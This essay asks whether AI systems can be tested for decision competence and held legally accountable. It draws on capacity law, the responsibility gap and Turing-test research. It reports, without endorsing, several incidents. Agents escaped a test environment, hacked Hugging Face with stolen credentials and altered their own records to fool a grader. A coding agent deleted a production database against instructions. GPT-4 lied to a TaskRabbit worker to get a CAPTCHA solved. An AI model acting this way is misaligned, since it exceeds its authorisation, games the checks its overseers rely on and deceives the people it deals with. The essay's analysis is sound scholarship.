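# Testing whether AI systems decide competently and knowingly enough to be held legally accountable

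## What the law asks of a decision-maker

Being legally accountable for a decision means having to answer for it in law, by paying, being punished or being restrained. When an AI system causes harm today, people and companies are held accountable. Some legal scholars and philosophers think a capable enough system might one day share that accountability, but only after showing that it decides well and knows what it is deciding. Decision competence here means reliably making sensible decisions across varied practical situations, including unfamiliar ones. Decision-awareness means representing that one is making a choice, what the options and consequences are, and what drove the choice. There is no established test of decision-awareness in machines. The nearest models are the tests that law and medicine apply to people, which have quite different purposes.

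In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was looking for information it needed to finish a task. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, reports that about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) were involved, and that they tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. OpenAI had set the task, but the agents themselves chose the break-in as a way to complete it, which raises the question of who is legally responsible.

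In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California argues that OpenAI is responsible. A criminal case would be harder to bring. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, points to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, which forbids *knowingly* accessing a computer without authorization. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was more open to a case about reckless testing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes. Under that approach, without evidence that anyone at OpenAI had such a purpose, nobody would be charged for conduct that could send a human hacker to prison.

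### Persons, capacity and attribution

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings qualify from birth, and companies qualify because legislatures found it useful. Legal personhood differs from legal capacity, which is the ability the law requires of someone before their decisions bind them or count against them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, makes much the same distinction between legal personhood and what he calls legal agency. Children are the clearest example, since they are legal persons but generally cannot enter contracts or be held responsible for their conduct as adults can.

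So legal personhood does not confer capacity. It does not require understanding either, since registrars do not test a new company's understanding before registering it. A legislature could in principle make an AI system a legal person, with a fund to compensate its victims, without anyone having tested whether it understands anything. The case for a test therefore has to rest on something other than legal personhood.

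Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. A company has no body or mind, so in law it can act or know something only through attribution. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two routes in US law. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. Courts can also treat the intent of senior officials as the company's own. The article draws a parallel with Roman law, in which slaves were not legal persons and masters were liable for their dealings. The master was liable in full if the slave had acted on direct orders, and otherwise only up to the value of the *peculium*, the fund the slave managed.

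Both American routes start from a human being. When an employee hacks a rival, the law can attribute the employee's intention to the employer. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law recognises no intention in it to attribute. Mukherjee and Chang describe an invented case in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches subordinate agents that harvest large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, knew of no specific infringement and had no real ability to supervise. The developer can reply that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. A court might reject some of these defences, since a developer who releases agents without limits looks careless, but each is at least arguable, and all rely on the AI having acted independently.

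### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this difficulty its usual name in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it, can freely decide to act, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this premise because their operating manuals specify what they will do. An operator who follows the manual takes on responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division no longer works for a machine that changes its own rules during use, because no manual can list what it will do next. Matthias imagines a learning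 elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had adjusted its own parameters to the traffic in the building. He also describes a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. He argues that nobody had enough control over these actions to justly take responsibility for them. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the law's conditions for blame because a machine chose the harmful step.

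The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes people, such as employers, pay for things they did not control. He partly concedes this in his notes, where he says that product liability differs between countries and that the elevator's maker might be responsible for failing to warn buyers. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since a civil suit was under way within four months, while the criminal case looks weak. A responsibility gap can also open even if a machine does not keep learning after it is sold. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented" while it was still testing them.

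If no human had the guilty state of mind, one response is to ask whether the machine had something close enough to it. Courts have long asked that sort of question about people.

### How the law tests human decision-makers

England and Wales have an unusually explicit test. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is unable to make a decision if unable to do any one of these things:

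- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it as part of the process of making the decision
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

"Or" joins the items in the list, so failing any one of them is enough. A patient who understands and remembers everything the surgeon said but cannot weigh it is in the same legal position as one who understood none of it. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, and of not deciding.

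The test is still not hard to pass. A person meets the first requirement if they can follow an explanation in simple language or with visual aids, and they may need to remember the information only for a short time. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test "functional" because it looks at the decision-making process, and it applies to one matter at a time. The charity Mind's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that capacity can vary over time and with the type of decision, so the same person may be able to choose where to live but unable to manage an inheritance.

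Under section 1 of the Act, everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision, such as refusing good advice or making a bad bargain, does not by itself show incapacity. Under section 2, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance.

The Act protects foolish choices as long as the process behind them works, but decision competence, as defined above, requires sensible ones. Decision-awareness also goes further than the Act, which doesn't require people to know what really drove their choice. Requiring both of an AI system would therefore set a stricter standard than English law sets for a patient refusing surgery. That may be justified on other grounds, but not by borrowing from human capacity law. The Act as it stands couldn't apply to a machine anyway, because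 section 2 also requires that the inability come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

The four abilities are still useful for locating a failure. In spring 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task at the software company PocketOS. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent dealt with the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that held the company's production database and backups, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*, though the company recovered its data two days later. The agent afterwards described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible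 action possible" and conceded that it should have asked first. Its account contains all the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences, so under the Act's scheme the natural place to look for the fault would be the third ability, using or weighing what one knows. But an explanation produced after the event is weak evidence of what the system represented before it acted.

Clinicians often also look for appreciation. Under the four-part standard that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in 1988, which American hospitals widely use, a patient must communicate a choice, understand the information, reason with it, and appreciate that it applies to his or her own situation. A woman who can repeat that untreated gangrene kills but insists that her own blackened foot is only dirty understands the danger without appreciating it. The English Act doesn't list appreciation separately,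 but she would probably fail its "use or weigh" requirement. Written questions alone would not reveal the same failure in an AI system that correctly answers every question about the danger of deleting live databases but then doesn't treat the database it is working on as live.

### Being bound and being blamed

The Mental Capacity Act covers a person's power to make decisions about their own life, such as medical treatment, where to live and how to spend money. The law sets separate thresholds for blame. In England the age of criminal responsibility is ten. The law conclusively presumes that a younger child cannot commit a crime, so courts do not examine what the particular child understood. A court can therefore convict a twelve-year-old of theft, even though most contracts bind people only from the age of eighteen.

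The insanity defence is narrower than the capacity test. Under the M'Naghten Rules, which English judges formulated in 1843, the accused must show that a disease of the mind caused such a defect of reason that he did not know the nature and quality of his act, or did not know that it was wrong. A man with psychosis may be unable to weigh a decision about his own medication and still know that he is stabbing someone and that he should not. He lacks capacity for the medical decision but has no insanity defence to the stabbing. US federal law uses a similar formula, with "appreciate" in place of "know". In both systems, courts presume that the accused was sane unless he proves otherwise. Passing these thresholds makes a person eligible for blame, but the prosecutor must still prove the state of mind that the offence requires, such as "knowingly" in the hacking statute.

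The law sets its lowest mental requirements for liability to pay compensation. In negligence cases, courts compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so an adult with a serious mental illness may owe damages for an accident that his illness left him unable to avoid.

Whether an AI system is competent enough to be accountable therefore depends on what accountability means. If it means paying victims out of a fund, human law gives little support for a demanding test of understanding. If it means punishment, the closest human standard is knowing what one is doing and that it is wrong. The capacity test becomes relevant when someone wants the system's choices to be legally binding, as in a contract. Proposals are hard to assess unless they specify the intended legal consequence.

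### Where AI systems stand now

Applying any of these tests to an AI system currently has no legal effect. Mukherjee and Chang note that AI is property under current US law and has no rights, duties or direct liability.

Some states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho was first, in 2022. Its law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, says that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not receive personhood, and it does not affect existing companies and municipalities. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law bars government entities from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning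 of "person" throughout the state's code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's entry for *HB 849* (2025).

Other bills are still pending or have stalled. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, including the four that passed. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have gone no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, in June, hoping to reintroduce revised versions of some of his AI proposals. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

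The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no provision for scientific review. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own laws. But while Idaho's law stands, a court there could not recognize an AI system as a legal person, whatever tests it had passed. The bills respond to a practical fear that companies will shift liability onto their software. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that a ban on AI liability does nothing to sharpen corporate accountability. This seems right, because ruling out AI liability does not settle which person or company is liable.

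Ordinary rules of attribution sometimes settle who is responsible for what an AI system does. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked from that reply, the policy did not cover completed travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part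 of Air Canada's website". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The *Moffatt* decision is weak authority. Air Canada never explained its argument, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to fellow private-law scholars, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The reasoning is still instructive because the tribunal based liability on the company's carelessness and never considered what the chatbot understood about bereavement fares.

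That works when the legal test is whether care was taken and there is a company to hold to it. It works less well for an offence that requires knowledge. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubted that existing US law covers rogue agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled that month, would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. It would close much of the gap without any need to examine the agents themselves.

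An agent with no owner is a harder case. Lopez, a campaigner who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines one that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own costs from a wallet only it controls, though he grants that nobody has yet documented such a system. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme that three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center modelled on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, regardless of what they understand. A city's error-prone advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, and its owner pays for the harm it does. A system that prioritises emergency patients is a pit bull, whose owner is more closely regulated. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval communities set out to eliminate.

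### The presumption runs the other way

The law presumes that an adult can make decisions, and anyone who disputes this must prove it wrong. A test for AI systems would start from the opposite presumption, so anyone who wanted to hold a system itself legally accountable would have to prove that it can decide.

The difference has reasons other than prejudice in favour of humans. Adults share enough experience and biology that the presumption that they are competent is usually right, and when it is wrong, the error at least tends to leave people free to run their own lives. Wrongly finding a machine competent could instead release the company that built it from liability, and that company would often be best placed to produce the evidence. For this reason Fourie, who is open to legal agency for AI, would add it to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, never substitute it for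 theirs.

English law once applied something similar to children. Until 1998 it presumed that a child between ten and thirteen was incapable of crime, and the prosecution had to prove both that the child had done the act and that the child knew it was seriously wrong, not just naughty. Judges treated running away as ambiguous evidence of that knowledge, because a child may run after mischief as readily as after a crime. The Hugging Face agents' attempt to falsify their own records is ambiguous in the same way. It might reflect some understanding that the break-in was forbidden, or only a learned tendency to do whatever raises a score.

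## The Turing test as a measure of understanding

The oldest proposal for finding out whether a machine understands anything is to question it and see whether its answers pass for a person's. Alan Turing set it out in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and lawyers writing about AI have borrowed it since at least 1992. AI systems now pass several versions of the test, but this is poor evidence that a system is fit to be held accountable for a decision, because these tests mostly measure how well it matches people's idea of a human being.

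### Turing's game

Turing began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, puts written questions to both, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator guess right. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) treats this comparison as a scoring rule, under which researchers should run both games and the machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man.

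Most later versions of the test drop the man and woman and have a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Some organisers have also taken a pass mark from a forecast in Turing's paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. On that basis, the University of Reading announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which probably made the interrogators more forgiving of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues object to the pass mark, arguing that Turing was making a prediction rather than setting a standard.

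Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and proposed the imitation game as a replacement. He defended it mainly by replying to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same is true of other people, and that in practice we rely on the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

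The best case for the Turing test is still that nobody can inspect another person's understanding directly. A doctor assessing a patient's capacity listens to what the patient says about the operation, and a jury infers what a defendant knew from the defendant's words and conduct. Anyone who accepts such evidence about people but rejects it about machines should explain why.

Turing also thought that conversation could probe a person's understanding in some depth. He imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day, when a spring day might do as well. The author says that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that teachers use oral examinations like this to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot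 fashion".

One reason for the difference is that the polite convention relies on more than conversation. Adults who speak fluently have nearly always learned much else along the way, such as what breaks when dropped and what makes other people angry. A machine might have become fluent without learning these things.

### Machines that pass

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known modern trials. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which one was human. A typical conversation had eight messages. A later experiment used new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

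The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's own phrases back into questions. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human, which would be 50% if interrogators were guessing.

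| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not just guessing. An earlier trial, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used ELIZA for the same purpose, but its interrogators talked to only one witness at a time, with no real person for comparison. The three-party version is harder for the machine, which makes the 73% more impressive.

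The persona effect is harder to reconcile with the idea that the Turing test measures understanding. GPT-4.5 presumably knew as much about the world without the persona, yet instructions on how to sound doubled its score. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that slang alone cannot explain a pass, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That seems right, since no amount of slang would have let ELIZA pass in a long conversation, but it shows only that passing takes considerable conversational skill as well as the right style.

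Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models might be less good at working out for themselves how to appear human. A newer model has since done this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as their human participants and had it write its own persona prompt. They ran the test in Finnish, in games of 30 to 100 minutes, and expected the model to fail because Finnish is thinly represented in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 interrogators, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. A sample that small could hide a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the result makes it hard to attribute the earlier passes to short games or American English.

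Machines have not passed every trial. When Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, with no time limit, all but one of their interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and the prompt told it to answer in formal language, which the San Diego results suggest was a handicap. Speech is also harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the most successful talking system for a person in 38% of its English conversations, compared with 87% for real English speakers. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 brief tests on tasks ranging from word association to estimating colours, and they describe a gap between machines and people that has narrowed but not closed.

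### What the interrogators go by

Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Critics often complain that the Turing test measures the gullibility of interrogators, who readily see a mind in simple programs. The San Diego transcripts partly support this, since ELIZA fooled almost a quarter of its interrogators in the five-minute games. But some interrogators had reasons, including one who picked ELIZA as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude".

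Few interrogators tried to find out what the witnesses understood. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation to explain their choices. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. In Finland, interrogators who relied on slang and phrasing were wrong more often than right, while those who tested for the known limits of language models tended to do better.

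*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that better interrogators would fix this. In the study, people and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and interrogators then saw one human and one machine answer to the same story. A simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. Human interrogators beat chance only modestly, although the same clues were available to them. GPT-5 was a much better interrogator, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

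But more skilled interrogators would make the test harder to pass without making it a better measure of understanding. A perfect interrogator in that experiment would identify GPT-5 by looking at commas and typing errors, which don't show whether it understood the story. A version of GPT-5 with messier punctuation would understand the story no better.

Jones and Bergen think the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This is the wrong quality to test for legal purposes, because young children and patients who lack capacity are as human as anyone, so being recognisably human does not show that someone can answer for a decision. In San Diego, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three out of four games, but this does not show that those people understood less than GPT-4.5 did.

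### Winning by pretending

Jones told his university that the test is "a game about lying for the models". In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) asks why anyone should connect intelligence with the ability to impersonate someone. He thinks Turing probably did not regard deception as a mark of intelligence, and that deception entered the test through the design of the game. In his alternative, an AI system joins an existing community of people who interact regularly and do not know a test is going on. It passes if, after enough interactions, they have not identified it as a computer. Ideally, its developers would not have built it to pass the test.

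Placing the system in a community has the advantage that it must keep up its performance over time, among people who have ordinary business with it. But the experimenters have to hide from the community that one of its members is a machine, so they do the deceiving instead of the system. And the community still judges whether the system seems human.

Deception causes a more specific problem for a test of decision-awareness. *The Turing Test and the Issue of Trust in AI Systems* (Stacewicz and Sołoducha, 2024) points out that a machine may have to give slow, incomplete or wrong answers to pass. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the total wrong by a hundred. To pass, a machine must also explain a choice as a person would, even if something quite different produced it. Decision-awareness includes representing what really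 produced the choice, so the test rewards plausible invented explanations, which a court would most need to detect.

A defender could answer that deceiving people well takes some grasp of what they believe, and that the law hardly treats skilled liars as incompetent. Concealment can also be evidence that someone knew they were doing wrong. In these trials, however, the researchers told the models to pass as human. Following that instruction well is evidence of skill but does not show that the models knew they were deceiving anyone or saw anything wrong with it.

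### The rulebook and the look-up table

The best-known philosophical objection is the Chinese Room, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rulebook to match the shapes and passes out symbols that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room appears to contain a Chinese speaker, but Searle does not understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

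The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though the whole system would be inside him. Critics think this begs the question, because a person who had really memorised such a rulebook might contain a second understanding he was unaware of. Segersven and Henttonen think Searle underrates how much competence fluent interaction requires, since passing as a member of a community normally takes tacit knowledge that people acquire by living in it.

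Nobody has settled this dispute, but it isn't particular to the Turing test. If Searle is right, no behaviour proves understanding, and a machine could make excellent decisions for years without understanding any of them. His argument would therefore count just as much against a behavioural test of decision competence. But courts have always had to infer what people know from what they say and do.

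In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block objected that passing the Turing test does not show how a machine produces its answers. He imagined programmers who write out and store every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine could pass the test, yet all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the process behind the behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

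The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, but that depends heavily on the length of the conversation. Suppose an interrogator could choose from only 1,000 possible messages at each turn. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, an interrogator typically sent each witness about four messages, so the table would need around 1,000⁴ entries, or a trillion, which a data centre could store. The fifteen-minute games, with about eleven messages, would need around 10³³ entries. An hour at the same pace would need around 10¹³², far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real interrogators can type vastly more than 1,000 different messages, so no existing system can be passing the test in Block's way.

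A milder version of his worry still applies, because a system might do well on familiar questions by drawing on the many answers in its training data. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to spot a machine, and they note that training data includes a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A test of competence would therefore need many situations that nobody has written about.

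### Talk without action

An interrogator can ask what a witness *would* do, but the answer has no consequences. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database might well have impressed an interrogator who asked it about live databases the day before.

Turing's game also doesn't check whether a witness's decisions are stable. Researchers repeat the game many times, but each conversation is different, and nobody gives the witness the same practical problem again with the names or the order of the options changed. A witness who decided the same case differently each time could still easily pass.

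Defenders of the test have tried to extend it. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its top award for a "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body, on the assumption that thinking needs one. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) extends the test to AI agents, with 2,160 trials covering every ordered pairing of nine models. These versions test more behaviour, but an agent still passes by resembling something else, so it could match a careless engineer perfectly by deleting databases just as often.

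### The test in legal argument

Lawyers have mostly used the Turing test to argue about legal status. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, finds that they have regularly invoked it since Lawrence Solum's 1992 article, although specialists no longer take it seriously as a technical measure. He says most writers argue that legal personhood for AI would be useful, and compare it with the personhood of companies. Many also assume, often without saying so, that a machine nobody can tell from a human would *deserve* a status like a human's. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could create a new category of person for AI, but that these arguments do not show that they should.

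Neither kind of argument gives the test much work to do, because legal personhood, unlike legal capacity, does not depend on showing any ability.

In *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Calderonio (2023) questioned a machine himself, using the conversational method of the Turing test. He examined how the responsibility gap arises in Italian criminal law, which requires both a causal link between a person's act and the harm and a mental element such as intent or fault. He argues that an AI system can remove the mental element while leaving the causal link intact.

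A user asked ChatGPT to write a meme on a racial theme, and it produced one with a caption he found strange. A few exchanges later in the same conversation, he repeated the request word for word, and ChatGPT refused, saying the subject was sensitive. He saw no apparent reason for the change. But ChatGPT's replies depend on the earlier conversation and usually involve some randomness in word choice, so the two requests were not quite the same case. A proper test of consistency would have needed many fresh conversations, and this is only one anecdote about a model from 2023.

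His legal conclusion does not really depend on how consistent ChatGPT is. Drawing on Searle, he argues that a machine processes symbols without understanding them, has no will of its own and acts only on human input, so responsibility must stay with the people who set it going. He even accepts that GPT-4 in effect passed a Turing test when it pretended to be blind to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. If a person did that, a lawyer would think of fraud before intelligence. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder problem for his view, because the human input did not include the decision to hack.

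### Testing the decisions instead

A high exam score is a less reliable sign of wider competence in a language model than in a person. Calderonio notes that GPT-4 passed a bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. A person who can do that can usually also read a client's letter, notice what it leaves out and remember a deadline, but a language model may not be able to. Jones and Bergen add that high scores on fixed tests may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts, which is why they value a test in which a person can follow up a weak reply. Researchers have tried other written tests, including Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but these don't allow follow-up questions either.

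Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, proposes to look at the task itself. He criticises the Turing test because it relies on the interrogator's subjective criteria, because the choice of questions can favour one side, and because it leaves out everything people do other than talk. His "replacement test" asks whether one system can take over a task from another. Let *S₂* be the present performer, say a human driver, and *S₁* the candidate. *C* is the context, such as a road network with its traffic rules, and *C*[*S*](*t*) is what system *S* does there in situation *t*. *P* is the criterion of success, for instance arriving without a collision. Then *S₁* can replace *S₂* if

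$$\forall t:\; P(t, C[S_2](t)) \Rightarrow P(t, C[S_1](t))$$

The candidate must succeed in every situation where the present performer does. The Turing test is a special case in which the task is answering questions and *P* stands for whatever the interrogator finds convincing.

Taken literally, the condition is very strict. An automated car that had a tenth as many crashes as human drivers would fail if it crashed once where a human would not have. The condition is also lenient in one respect, since it requires nothing of the system in situations where the human fails. A regulator would probably prefer to compare rates of failure, weighted by how bad the failures are. Testing also cannot show that a complex system meets the condition. Sifakis explains that testers can refute a claim about all situations by finding one counterexample, but can confirm it only for the simplest systems, with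 no memory and a finite list of inputs.

The choice of the success criterion *P* matters most. Engineers can define a collision precisely, but they have no comparable definition of a sensible decision about whether to evict a tenant or report a suspicious payment. Sifakis concedes that some success criteria are hard to define rigorously. For such tasks, whoever writes the criterion decides much of what counts as competence.

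The replacement test also covers only half of what a court might want to know, because *P* compares situations with outcomes, and a system could meet it without representing that it was making a choice. Stacewicz and Sołoducha start with the other half, whether a system decides knowingly. They propose a test that does not reward imitation. An examiner who knows the machine's internal rules would check its explanations against them, and the test would also examine whether the machine can learn from correction. They would reject even the "moral Turing test", in which a machine counts as a moral agent if its answers to ethical questions pass for a person's, because those answers may not reflect how it decides. Their proposal is attractive, but no examiner could yet check a neural network's explanations this way if Sifakis was right in 2023 that such networks allow only black-box testing, in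 which the examiner sees only inputs and outputs.

A decision-competence test along Sifakis's lines, with repeated and altered cases added to check consistency, would compare with Turing's as follows.

| | Turing test | Decision-competence test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester observes | A written conversation, often lasting five to fifteen minutes | Decisions and their results in many practical situations, some of them unfamiliar, with cases repeated and irrelevant details changed |
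| Who judges | Usually laypeople, each using their own idea of how a human sounds | People who know the task, or an automatic check, using criteria fixed in advance |
| What counts as a pass | Interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human | The system does at least as well as a competent person in the same role, and stays consistent |
| How a system can fool it | A persona, slang, deliberate mistakes or feigned ignorance | Prior training on the test cases, good behaviour only under test, tampering with the grader, or exploiting a criterion that omits something important |

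## The case for testing a machine before holding it accountable

A test like this would be expensive to build and easy to dispute, so its supporters have to explain why a machine should be tested before it is held accountable. They mainly argue that a legal duty works only on someone who can understand it. A ban on dumping waste in a river changes what a factory manager does because the manager can read it, see that it covers the factory's waste pipe, and close the pipe. Imposing the duty on the pipe itself would achieve nothing, since a pipe can't understand or follow a rule. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) attributes the point to the jurist John Chipman Gray, who asked why anyone would impose a legal duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it.

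*Consciousness and liability of non-human intelligence* (Marcos, 2022) develops the argument using four senses of responsibility distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A captain is responsible for a ship because of the captain's role, and a falling coconut is responsible for a death if it caused it. An adult of sound mind has what Hart called capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand what the law requires, deliberate about it and act on the decision. The fourth sense is legal liability, which Marcos argues depends above all on capacity-responsibility. He imagines an elephant, an autonomous military robot and a man who each kill somebody. All three caused a death, but the elephant could not have understood the law against killing or decided to obey it. Whether to convict the robot depends on whether its mental capacities are more like the elephant's or the man's.

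In 1916 a circus elephant called Mary killed one of her trainers in the United States, and her captors hanged her. Most people would now find this grotesque, but only some of their reasons apply to machines. Mary suffered, and it was unfair to punish her for breaking a rule she could not have known about. Neither objection applies to a machine that has no feelings or interests. But the hanging also did nothing to deter other elephants, and it put the blame on Mary rather than on the people who had made her perform. Those objections do apply to machines. Deleting a chatbot as a punishment would not deter other chatbots, and it might help the developer avoid blame.

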